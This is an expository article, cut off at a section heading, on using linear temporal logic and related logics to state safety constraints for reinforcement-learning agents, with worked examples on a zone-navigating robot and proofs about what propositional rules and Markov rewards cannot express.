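# Temporal logic as a language for safety constraints on learned agents

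## Agents, traces and two ways of writing a rule

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about what holds at different times, such as "the alarm stays on until someone resets it". Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a single sequence of steps. It adds operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not". Engineers write requirements in LTL because every formula has an exact meaning and is either true or false of the complete record of a run.

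A learned agent is a system that learns how to choose actions through training rather than following hand-written rules. Nobody can find its limits in its code, so the people who train it have to state them separately. Many of these limits concern order and timing, such as the rule that a car must wait at a red light until it turns green. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that traffic regulations are difficult to translate into inequalities over an agent's current state and action, the form that common methods of safe training expect.

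Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic into program verification, which is proving that software behaves correctly. This version had operators only for "always" and "eventually"; "next" and "until" came later, according to Vardi (2025) in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. Temporal logic reached learned agents through automated planning, where researchers used formulas as goals and as constraints on plans, and then through work on agents that must satisfy a formula with the highest possible probability in an uncertain environment. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) started from this later work in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

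### The agent and its environment

A robot drives around a walled floor painted with red, blue and green zones. It must never enter red, and it must stay out of blue until it has visited green. This example is a simplified form of ZoneEnv, a simulated world that *LTL2Action* (2021) introduced for agents that take instructions as LTL formulas. ZoneEnv has eight circular zones, two in each of four colours, and the simulator places the zones and the robot at random at the start of every episode. The robot steers, accelerates forwards or backwards, and senses the zones by lidar. An episode times out after 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents in a world of coloured zones, and they give "avoid blue until green" as an example of a requirement there.

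The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, it has five parts:

- a set S of states (for the robot: its position, heading and speed, and where the zones lie);
- a set A of actions (steer left, accelerate, and so on);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
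- a reward r(s, a), a number that the agent earns for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the transition probabilities: they depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

A policy, written π, is the agent's way of choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Such a policy is stationary, because the choice depends only on the present state. If the robot's state holds no record of past visits, a stationary policy gives the same action probabilities at the edge of a blue zone whether or not the robot has been to green. Kasenberg and Scheutz also allow policies that depend on everything the agent has done so far.

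A policy running in an MDP produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. ZoneEnv uses γ = 0.998, so a reward that arrives after 500 steps keeps about 37 per cent of its value. Both the transitions and the policy are random, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Reinforcement learning therefore searches by trial and error for a policy π that maximizes the expected return J(π).

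### Rewards, costs and a budget

Nothing in an MDP separates what the agent should achieve from what it must not do. A designer can subtract points for entering red, but then enough reward on the far side of the zone will pay for the trip. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Its usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Besides the reward there is a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for every step in a red zone and 0 elsewhere, and a budget d. The problem becomes:

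maximise J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected sum of costs, with or without discounting. A designer with several worries can add several costs, each with its own budget.

The constraint applies only to the expected cost, which is an average over runs. Suppose the robot can reach its destination by a shortcut that spends one step in red, for a return of 10, or by a detour that avoids red, for a return of 6. The budget is 0.5 and there is no discounting. Always taking the shortcut has a cost of 1, which is over budget. Always taking the detour is allowed and earns 6. But a robot that tosses a coin between the routes has an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and an expected return of 8, and no permitted policy does better. Altman proved that the best policy in a constrained process may have to be random in this way. This robot drives through red on half of its runs and still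 meets its constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can stay within its budget on average and still produce isolated unsafe actions.

A stricter version requires the cost to stay below a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples from engineering: a cap on the torque in a robot arm, a minimum distance between cars, and an altitude corridor for a drone. They add that such hard limits are difficult to learn, and that designers often enforce them with a separate filter on the agent's actions.

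### From trajectory to trace

A trajectory consists of positions, speeds and motor commands, while logic operates on statements that are true or false. Atomic propositions are basic statements about the trajectory that are true or false at each step. The robot example uses three, "red", "blue" and "green", each short for "the robot is in a zone of this colour". A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. Three propositions give eight possible sets, but if zones do not overlap, only four can occur: {red}, {blue}, {green} and the empty set ∅, for open floor.

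Applying L to each state of a trajectory, and dropping the actions, gives its trace. If the robot starts on open floor, crosses a green zone, crosses a blue one and comes out on open floor again, and each stage takes one step, the trace begins

∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅.

A trace leaves out much of the detail in a trajectory. A trajectory that misses a red zone by a centimetre and one that misses it by ten metres can have the same trace, in which case no formula over these propositions can distinguish them. If speed matters, the designer has to add a proposition such as "fast" and specify the speed at which it becomes true. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, works on the measurements themselves.

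Checking a formula also requires a labelling function. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulas, notes that work in this area typically assumes one is available. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors. On a real robot, these could be a camera and a classifier that report "green" when the wheels are on green. If the classifier mistakes blue for green, the formula will be checked correctly but against the wrong trace.

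### Rules for one step at a time

The simplest kind of rule, a propositional rule, combines atomic propositions with "and", "or" and "not" and is checked at each step separately. Two examples are "not red" and "not (fast and blue)", which bans speeding in blue zones. A trace obeys the rule if every set in it passes, so the order of the sets doesn't matter. The engineering limits on torque, distance and altitude can all be written this way if there are propositions such as "torque within limit".

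"Not red" fully expresses the robot's first requirement. A propositional rule can't express the requirement about blue, because such rules refer only to the current step and this requirement depends on where the robot has been.

### Always, eventually, next, until

LTL adds four operators, G, F, X and U, to the propositional connectives. Their standard definitions use infinite traces b₀, b₁, b₂, …, where each bᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. The clauses below follow the definition in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), with φ and ψ standing for any formulas.

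- A proposition p holds at step i if p is a member of bᵢ.
- "not φ" holds at step i if φ does not, and "φ and ψ" holds at step i if both parts do.
- X φ (next) holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ (until) holds at step i if there is a step j ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ (eventually) is short for "true U φ": φ holds at some step j ≥ i.
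- G φ (always) is short for "not F not φ": φ holds at every step j ≥ i.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The robot's two requirements become

G(not red) and (not blue U green).

"Not blue U green" groups as (not blue) U green. The English version refers to the past, to whether the robot *has visited* green. The formula is evaluated at step 0 over the whole run that follows, and it expresses the same rule without a past operator. The direction of time is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues gloss "φ holds at time t" as a statement about behaviour up to time t, but under the clauses above, the steps before t don't matter.

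In LTL, the future includes the present. Vardi (2008) notes in *From Church and Prior to PSL* that φ U ψ is already true if ψ holds now, which is why LTL needs a separate "next" operator. A robot that must avoid blue until it reaches green has therefore met this requirement at step 0 if it starts in a green zone. "Until" also does not require φ to become false once ψ holds, so the robot may enter blue or keep avoiding it after reaching green.

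To evaluate the operators by hand, take the run from before and let the robot remain on open floor for ever afterwards: ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, ∅, …

- G(not red): no set contains red, so the formula is true.
- F green: green holds at step 1, so it is true.
- X green: at step 0, look at step 1, which contains green. True. Evaluated at step 1 instead, X green would be false, since step 2 contains only blue.
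- not blue U green: choose j = 1, where green holds. The only earlier step is step 0, and blue is false there. True. The blue at step 2 comes after j and does no harm.

Exchanging the two zones gives a run with the same sets in a different order: ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, ∅, …. F green is still true, but the until formula is now false. The only step with green is j = 2, so "not blue" must hold at steps 0 and 1, and it fails at step 1.

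Operators can also nest. G(blue → F green), where the arrow means "if … then", is true if, whenever the robot is in blue, it is in green at the same step or later. G F green is true if the robot visits green infinitely often. F G green is true if at some point the robot enters green and never leaves.

### What "until" demands, and a weaker form

The formula "not blue U green" requires a robot to stay out of blue until it reaches green, and also to reach green eventually. A robot that does nothing has the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … for ever. It might seem to obey the English rule "keep out of blue until you have visited green", since it never enters blue, but it violates the formula because U requires a step j at which green holds.

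Often a designer wants only the ban. The weak until, written W, drops the errand:

φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) or G φ.

The formula "not blue W green" is true if the robot reaches green without having touched blue, or if it never touches blue. The strong form also requires that ψ eventually holds, so φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) and F ψ. The table gives the value of each formula at step 0 of four runs, all of which end on open floor and stay there.

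| Formula | Green, then blue: ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, … | Blue, then green: ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, … | Idle: ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, … | Green, then red: ∅, {green}, {red}, ∅, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(not red) | true | true | true | false |
| F green | true | true | false | true |
| X green | true | false | false | true |
| not blue U green | true | false | false | true |
| not blue W green | true | false | true | true |
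| G(not red) and (not blue U green) | true | false | false | false |

Strong and weak until differ only on the idle run, and everyday English does not settle which one a speaker means. If the robot's reward already gives it somewhere to go and the formula is there to keep it safe, the weak form is the natural choice, because a robot with no reason to enter blue then does not have to visit green either. If the formula is the robot's only instruction, the weak form is a poor choice, because the robot can satisfy it by standing still. The running example keeps the strong form, which requires the robot to visit green.

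### When the trace ends

Real runs end, for example when a battery runs out or a simulator cuts off an episode. LTL over finite traces, or LTLf, uses the same formulas as LTL but adjusts the clauses that define when they hold. De Giacomo and Vardi set out these clauses in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Let "last" be the number of the final step. Then X φ holds at step i if i < last and φ holds at step i + 1, and φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ last and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. So F φ means that φ holds at some step from now to the end, and G φ means that φ holds at every step from now to the end.

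Suppose the first run of the table stops after three steps: ∅, {green}, {blue}, with last = 2. G(not red) is true because none of the three steps contains red. F green is true because step 1 contains green. X green is true at step 0 because step 1 exists and contains green. "Not blue U green" is true with j = 1, as before.

Step 2 is the final step, so it has no next step, and X blue and X(not blue) are both false there. This means "not X blue" is true while "X(not blue)" is false, although the two are equivalent over infinite traces. For this reason LTLf has two versions of next. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of several temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, calls them strong next and weak next. At the end of a trace, strong next is false and weak next is true, whatever follows the operator. A requirement such as "after every step in blue, the next step is outside blue" needs weak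 next if a run that stops in blue should count as acceptable.

Weak until also works on finite traces. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) describes φ W ψ as "φ holds until either ψ holds or time ends". On an idle three-step run (∅, ∅, ∅), the weak form of the blue requirement is true, while the strong form and F green are false.

If traces are finite, a robot that idles for all three steps of a trace has violated F green. If traces are infinite, three idle steps don't settle the matter, because the robot may still reach green later. In ZoneEnv, a robot that is two steps short of green when the 1,000 steps run out has violated "not blue U green" under the finite reading, but it would have satisfied the rule with a limit of 1,002 steps. The time limit is therefore part of the requirement, though a programmer may have chosen it for convenience.

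Some formulas change meaning when they are applied to finite traces. Over infinite traces, G F green means that the robot keeps returning to green forever, and F G green means that it eventually stays there. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both mean that green holds at the last step. If a designer writes G F green for a patrol robot but trains it in episodes checked under LTLf, the formula requires only that the robot finish in a green zone. De Giacomo and Vardi also observe that work in artificial intelligence often applied LTL to finite traces with little discussion of such differences.

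### A formula as a constraint on a policy

A formula is true or false of one trace, whereas a policy produces many traces, some likelier than others. The link is a probability: the chance that a run of the policy yields a trace that satisfies the formula. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attach a threshold to it and pose the training problem as

maximise J(π), subject to: the probability that a run satisfies φ is at least 1 − p,

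where p is the risk of violation that the designer will accept. This has the shape of constrained reinforcement learning, with the expected cost replaced by the probability that a whole run goes wrong. The coin-tossing robot, which met a cost budget of 0.5, satisfies G(not red) with probability one half and fails any threshold above that.

A cost can express "never red" as well as a formula can. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters red, the run ends there, and costs are not discounted, then the expected cost equals the probability of violating G(not red). A budget of p therefore limits that probability to p. A cost c(s, a) cannot express the blue requirement if the state doesn't record visits to green, because it assigns a single value to driving into a blue zone from a given spot, and the same move can be a violation on one run and permitted on another.

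## What temporal formulas can say that propositional rules cannot

Neither a cost function on single steps nor a propositional rule can express "no blue before green". A short proof shows this for propositional rules, and it applies to every requirement about order.

### Why no propositional rule can express order

Smith and Vardi (2021) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the truth of a propositional formula at a position in a trace depends only on the propositions that hold there. Any propositional rule β over "red", "blue" and "green" can therefore only divide the possible sets of these propositions into permitted and forbidden ones. Checking β at every step is the same as checking the LTL formula G β.

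Now take the two runs from the earlier table:

- green, then blue: ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, …
- blue, then green: ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, …

If β accepts the run that visits green first, then it permits the sets ∅, {green} and {blue}. The run that visits blue first contains only these sets, so β accepts it too. The same reasoning works in the other direction. Every propositional rule therefore accepts both runs or rejects both, so none can express the blue requirement, which accepts only one.

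Only four sets can occur in the robot example, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible propositional rules, each permitting some sets and forbidding the rest. Two of them permit ∅, {green} and {blue} together: "not red" and the empty rule that permits everything. These two rules accept both runs, and the other 14 reject both. With only propositional rules, a designer has to either ban blue even for robots that went to green first or allow it even for robots that did not.

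Whether a trace satisfies a propositional rule depends only on which sets occur in it, not on their order, how often they occur or the gaps between them. So if a requirement treats two traces differently although they contain the same sets, no propositional rule can express it. Adding more rules doesn't help, because obeying β₁ and β₂ at every step is the same as obeying the single rule "β₁ and β₂". Letting the rule mention the current action doesn't help either, because the same argument applies to pairs of a set and an action. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) use rules of this kind, such as limits on a car's current speed and distance from the road edge, and plan an extension to temporal logic for its "enhanced expressiveness".

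Propositional rules also cannot require that something eventually happen. If a rule accepts a trace, it also accepts any trace whose sets all appear in that one. A rule that allows the robot to cross open floor on its way to green also allows it to stay on open floor forever, so propositional rules cannot express F green.

### Common kinds of requirement

The same test shows which everyday requirements need temporal operators. For each formula in the table, the last two columns give a run that satisfies it and a run that violates it, both made from the same sets. When such a pair exists, no propositional rule can express the requirement.

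| Kind | Requirement on the robot | Formula | Satisfies it | Violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | never enter red | G(not red) | no such pair exists | no such pair exists |
| Precedence | no blue before green | not blue W green | ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, … | ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, … |
| Response | after blue, go to green at some point | G(blue → F green) | ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, … | ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, … |
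| Response within a deadline | after blue, reach green within two steps | G(blue → (green or X green or X X green)) | ∅, {blue}, ∅, {green}, ∅, … | ∅, {blue}, ∅, ∅, {green}, ∅, … |
| Recurrence | keep returning to green | G F green | ∅, {green}, ∅, {green}, … (alternating for ever) | ∅, {green}, ∅, ∅, … (open floor for ever) |
| Sequence | visit green and later blue | F(green and F blue) | ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, … | ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, … |

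Only absence requirements, under which something must never happen, reduce to a propositional rule. They include the engineering limits on torque and distance, and temporal logic adds only the "always" that everyone already assumes.

Precedence and sequence are easy to confuse, and an instruction like "go to green, then blue" could mean either one. The run ∅, {blue}, {green}, {blue}, ∅, … satisfies the sequence formula because the robot visits blue after green, but it breaks the precedence rule at its first blue step. Safety constraints are usually precedence rules, while errands are usually sequences.

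The two runs in the deadline row visit the same zones in the same order and differ only in how long the robot takes. Counting the steps in LTL is possible but clumsy. A deadline of two steps takes three alternatives, and a deadline of 1,000 steps written the same way takes 1,001.

### The memory objection

The best objection to the argument is that, even granting the proof, a propositional rule is enough if the state includes memory. Suppose the robot has one bit of memory, m, which becomes true when it first enters green and stays true from then on. If m counts as an atomic proposition, the blue requirement becomes the propositional rule "not (blue and not m)". The two runs no longer contain the same sets, because the lawful one enters blue with {blue, m} and the unlawful one with {blue}.

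The objection is correct, and methods for training agents rely on it by using an automaton built from the formula to supply the memory. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that combining an environment with such automata makes temporal objectives Markovian and leaves the agents' payoffs unchanged. It adds that practical objectives tend to have little nesting, so existing tools build their automata in milliseconds. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) similarly notes that reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, have an internal state that lets the reward depend on more than the current state and action. For a robot with one zone to visit, then, adding memory takes almost no computation.

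What the objection doesn't do is remove time from the specification. The rule "not (blue and not m)" means "no blue before green" only because of the way m changes. At step 0, m is true exactly if green is, and afterwards

G(X m ↔ (m or X green)),

where the double arrow means "exactly if". This is a temporal formula. If a programmer changes the update so that m becomes false again whenever the robot recharges, the propositional rule stays word for word the same and the robot now needs a fresh visit to green after every charge. Anyone who wants to know what the rule requires has to read the update code as well, whereas "not blue W green" contains the whole requirement.

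Someone also has to decide what the agent should remember. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) discusses this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An agent that stored its entire history could obey any conceivable norm, but it would never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalise from one state to another. The robot has over a million possible histories after ten steps (4¹⁰, with four sets to choose from at each step), but the blue requirement only distinguishes two cases. The agent could instead separate two otherwise identical states only if their histories differ in a way that matters to a norm, which Arnold and colleagues call "moral splitting". They point out that inverse reinforcement learning cannot find these splits by itself. A temporal formula determines them, because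 one can compute from it which differences between histories affect the verdict.

The memory can also become large. Ten rules of the form "not this zone before that one", each with its own pair of zones, need ten bits, or 1,024 combinations, and a deadline of 1,000 steps needs a counter. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of an LTLf formula. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* reports an exponential improvement in computing the automaton for formulas that refer only to the past. The blue requirement can be written naturally in this form, as "whenever the robot is in blue, it has at some point been in green".

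Some temporal requirements cannot be expressed by a rule checked at every step, even if the rule can use memory. One example is F green over infinite traces, which requires the robot to reach green eventually. A robot that has idled for n steps can still drive to green, so the rule must permit each of those steps, however large n is. It therefore permits every step of a run that idles forever, and that run violates F green. Automata for infinite traces solve this with an extra condition, for example that the run must pass through certain automaton states infinitely often. No check on single steps can replace that condition.

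### Safety and liveness

Requirements that a step-by-step check can enforce, given enough memory, are safety properties. F green belongs to a different class, the liveness properties. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms into the study of programs in 1977, with the informal reading that bad things don't happen and good things do. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in 1985:

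- A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A requirement is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies the requirement.

G(not red) is a safety property because no later step can make up for entering red. The weak form of the blue requirement is also a safety property, since a step in blue before any visit to green cannot be undone. Response, recurrence and sequence are liveness properties because a robot that has not yet reached green could still go there. Adding a deadline turns response into a safety property. If the robot must reach green within two steps of being in blue, it violates the requirement once two steps pass without green.

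Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The strong until in the running example splits into "not blue W green" (safety) and F green (liveness).

A monitor is a program that watches a run and raises an alarm once a violation is certain. The split between safety and liveness determines which violations it can detect. Every violation of a safety property becomes certain at some step, but a violation of a liveness property never does, because even after a million idle steps the robot could still drive to green. A finite run can therefore expose a violation of "not blue U green" only if the robot breaks the safety part. A finite run can also prove F green, by reaching green, but it cannot prove G(not red), and it can neither prove nor refute G F green.

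These definitions consider every continuation one can write down, including physically impossible ones. If the robot falls into a pit with no way out, it can no longer satisfy F green in practice, but the definitions still count continuations that contain green. A monitor with a model of the environment could raise an alarm as soon as the robot falls in.

The technical meaning of "safety" is also narrower than the everyday one. The rule "If someone falls, the robot eventually calls for help" is meant to protect people, but it is a liveness property. If the robot keeps postponing the call, there is no particular moment at which it breaks the rule, so a designer should add a deadline.

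If runs are finite, every formula is definitely true or false by the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is then not quite the right word for F green, since liveness properties in the mathematical sense are those that no finite run can settle.

### Measured quantities and deadlines

LTL counts steps and sees only true or false, but designers usually think in seconds and metres. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with signals, which are measured quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, such as "v ≤ 0.5" for a speed v in metres per second. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" stay as they are, and each temporal operator carries a time interval [a, b]:

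- F[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some time between t + a and t + b.
- G[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at every time between t + a and t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds from t up to t′.

Let d be the robot's distance in metres from the nearest red zone. The formula

G[0,60] (d ≤ 1 → F[0,2] v ≤ 0.5)

requires that, at any moment in the first minute when the robot is within a metre of red, its speed drop to half a metre per second or less within two seconds. Suppose the robot comes within a metre at t = 10, travelling at 1.5 metres per second. If it has slowed to 0.5 by t = 11.4, it has met the requirement for t = 10. If it is still faster than that throughout the two seconds, the violation is certain at t = 12. Since both statements involve numbers, STL can also measure by how much a run satisfies or misses a formula,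 a quantity called robustness.

When a computer samples its sensors at fixed intervals, LTL can express the deadlines in STL. With ten samples a second, "within two seconds" means at one of 21 samples, and each threshold can become an atomic proposition. For this reason, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats STL as equivalent to LTL in discrete environments with discrete time. STL is still useful there for its shorter formulas, familiar units and numerical margin.

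### Temporal formulas and reward functions

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition. A sum of such rewards is more flexible than a propositional rule, since it can include a reward for reaching green. But without discounting, the sum of rewards or costs for being in each zone doesn't depend on the order of visits. Discounting makes the sum depend on timing, but it can still favor an unlawful run over a lawful one. With a cost of 1 for each step in blue, the lawful run ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, … has a discounted cost of γ². A robot that never visits green and stays on open floor until it enters blue at step 3, for one step, incurs a cost of γ³, which is less.

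Arnold and colleagues argue that this weakness matters for machine ethics. They wrote against the hope that inverse reinforcement learning alone could align an artificial agent with human values. People judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and alternatives not taken, they argue, and norms have "unavoidably temporal dimensions". Their technical example has three states:

- In s₀, p holds. The only action leads to s₁.
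- In s₁, q holds. Action a₁ leads to s₂ and action a₂ leads to s₀.
- In s₂, r and s hold. The only action leads to s₁.

The first norm, G(p → X(q and X r)), requires that whenever p holds, q holds at the next step and r at the step after. The second, G(s → X(q and X not r)), requires that whenever s holds, q holds at the next step and r is false at the step after. In state s₁, the agent must therefore choose a₁ if it came from s₀ and a₂ if it came from s₂. Correct behaviour alternates between a₁ and a₂ forever.

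Every Markov reward in a finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy that never randomises, and such a policy always makes the same choice in s₁. So no reward function can make alternation better than every stationary policy. (A reward of zero everywhere makes alternation optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too.) Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of any stationary policy at one half, which understates their case. An agent that always chooses a₂ keeps returning to s₀ and breaks the first norm every time. An agent that always chooses a₁ is right on its first visit to s₁ and wrong on every later one. If the agent chooses a₁ with probability x, its long-run failure rate is x² + (1 − x)², which is one half when x = 1/2 and higher otherwise.

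In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks Markov rewards can capture. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures. In their main definition, a reward captures a set of acceptable policies if it makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

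One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses a different action in each state. There are two such policies. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because the two policies choose different actions there. Any combination of actions is then optimal, including the two unacceptable policies that use the same action in both states. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state contains only the agent's coordinates. No Markov reward makes the four constant policies, and only those, optimal.

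If there are propositions for the agent's moves, LTL can express the grid task as (G left) or (G right) or (G up) or (G down). A propositional rule cannot express it, for much the same reason that a reward cannot. If the rule permits a run of only left moves and a run of only right moves, it also permits any mixture of the two.

Inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting, using small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The same work gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists for a given finite environment and task, and produces one if it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024)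 derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward suffices for three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of histories grows quickly with their length. Their theorem therefore does not answer the objection that adding memory to the state would solve the problem. If the state on the grid records the agent's first move, a reward can penalise every later move that differs from it. The theorem concerns rewards over a given state, and it implies that a designer's state may hold too little information for the intended task.

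Rewards can also rank policies in ways that LTL cannot. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings each can produce. LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula. In a deterministic environment, a policy that never randomises produces a single run, so this probability is 0 or 1, and no formula can put three such policies in strict order. If three routes to green take 10, 12 and 15 seconds, a reward can rank all three, but a formula can only split them into two groups, such as those that meet a deadline and those that miss it.

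But temporal formulas have the advantage over rewards for events with no deadline. Suppose a robot stands beside a green zone and enters it with probability ε at each step. The probability that it eventually enters is 1 for any ε above zero, however small, and 0 when ε is zero. Subramani and colleagues prove that neither discounted Markov rewards nor reward machines can produce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected return only slightly. Their comparison covers stationary policies in finite environments and does not address how hard each kind of objective is to optimise. The result supports the division of labour in constrained training, where a reward grades performance and a formula sets a limit, but it gives no reason to replace rewards with formulas in general.

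### What LTL cannot express

Hans Kamp established the exact power of temporal logic in 1968. In the version that Rabinovich (2014), in *A Proof of Kamp's theorem*, proves, a temporal logic with "until" and its past counterpart "since" can express exactly the same conditions on a moment in time as first-order logic over an ordered sequence of moments. First-order logic here means formulas that talk about individual steps ("there is a step y", "for every step z"), compare their order, and state which propositions hold at them. The blue requirement in this language reads

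there is a step y such that green holds at y, and for every step z < y, blue does not hold at z.

The future operators are enough for a formula evaluated at the start of a trace, and De Giacomo and Vardi record the same equivalence for LTLf. So if a designer can state a requirement in terms of steps and their order, an LTL formula for it exists. That formula may be enormous, however. Rabinovich notes that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the increase in length, even over finite traces.

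First-order logic cannot count steps in twos. A requirement such as "the robot is in green at every even step" (steps 0, 2, 4 and so on) therefore has no LTL formula. The obvious attempt is

green and G(green → X X green),

which does force green at steps 0, 2, 4, …. But it demands too much. If the robot also happens to be in green at step 1, the formula requires green at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, which the requirement leaves free. De Giacomo and Vardi list "φ holds at some even step" among the conditions that LTLf cannot express, and "at every even step" is then impossible too, because negating it gives a condition of that form.

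A finite automaton handles the requirement with two states: it switches between them at each step and checks for green in one of them. Finite automata match a stronger logic, monadic second-order logic, which can also refer to sets of steps. De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside temporal formulas and has the full power of automata. In LDLf the requirement is

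[(true; true)*] green,

which means that after any number of double steps, green holds. The extra power does not raise the worst-case complexity of deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula, which is PSPACE-complete for LTLf and LDLf alike. Smith and Vardi obtain the same result for a variant that uses automata directly in place of regular expressions, and automata can be exponentially shorter.

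Few safety constraints mention even-numbered steps, but a constraint can depend on parity without mentioning it. If one press of a button locks a brake and the next press releases it, "never drive with the brake locked" depends on whether the number of presses is odd. LTL cannot express this constraint if "button pressed" is the only proposition about the brake. Adding the proposition "brake locked" makes it a propositional rule, so the memory objection is useful advice here: record the relevant history in the state.

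LTL also cannot require that the robot enter red on fewer than one run in a hundred, because each formula describes a single run. Constrained training therefore puts the probability threshold outside the formula.

An LTL formula also cannot compare runs with each other. Suppose a delivery robot's route must not reveal its cargo. A policy that always turns left is acceptable, as is one that always turns right, but a policy that turns left with letters and right with medicine is not. Each run of the unacceptable policy is also a possible run of one of the acceptable policies, so any LTL formula that holds on all runs of both acceptable policies also holds on all runs of the unacceptable one.

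Linear-time logics cannot express possibility, for a similar reason. "The robot can always get back to its charger" is a claim about runs that could happen, and De Giacomo and Vardi observe that these logics deal only with the run that does happen. The formula G F charger is not a substitute, because it requires the robot to keep going back.

### Temporal and deontic operators

LTL also has no way to mark a formula as an obligation. G(not red) could be a prohibition, a prediction about a careful robot, or a fact about a floor without red zones. Deontic logic, the logic of norms, has the operators O ("it is obligatory that") and P ("it is permitted that"). Arnold and colleagues combine these with temporal operators and write a norm as G(C → O φ), where C is a propositional condition that activates the norm and φ is a temporal formula that states the duty. For example, "Whenever the robot has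 been in blue, it must eventually go to green" becomes G(blue → O F green).

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that earlier methods from Scheutz's group, which gave norms to learning agents as LTL formulas, did not represent obligations and prohibitions explicitly. Their own example is a supermarket, where a shopper must take a basket and later pay:

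F(O has(agent, basket) and F O paid(agent, shopped items)).

Without the O, this formula becomes F(has(agent, basket) and F paid(agent, shopped items)). If a shopper takes a basket and leaves without ever paying, the plain temporal formula is false, but the deontic formula can still be true because the obligation to pay existed even though the shopper broke it. LTL has no counterpart for permission, so "the robot may enter blue once it has been to green" is expressed only by the absence of a formula that forbids it.

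In training, the lack of an O operator often does no harm, because using a formula as a constraint already makes it binding. The lack matters after a violation. Once the robot has spent one step in red, G(not red) is false of the whole run, whatever the robot does next, so the formula gives it no reason to leave. A designer who wants the robot to leave at once needs a fallback requirement such as G(red → X not red), which constrains the robot only when it is in red.

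## Training an agent under a temporal formula

A formula is true or false of a whole run, but reinforcement learning improves a policy using rewards and costs that arrive at each step. If the robot learns only at the end of a 1,000-step run whether it satisfied the formula, it has little information about which actions to change. The result can also depend on something the current state doesn't show, such as an earlier visit to green. An automaton keeps track of this history, and a numerical score can replace the true-or-false result.

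### An automaton as memory

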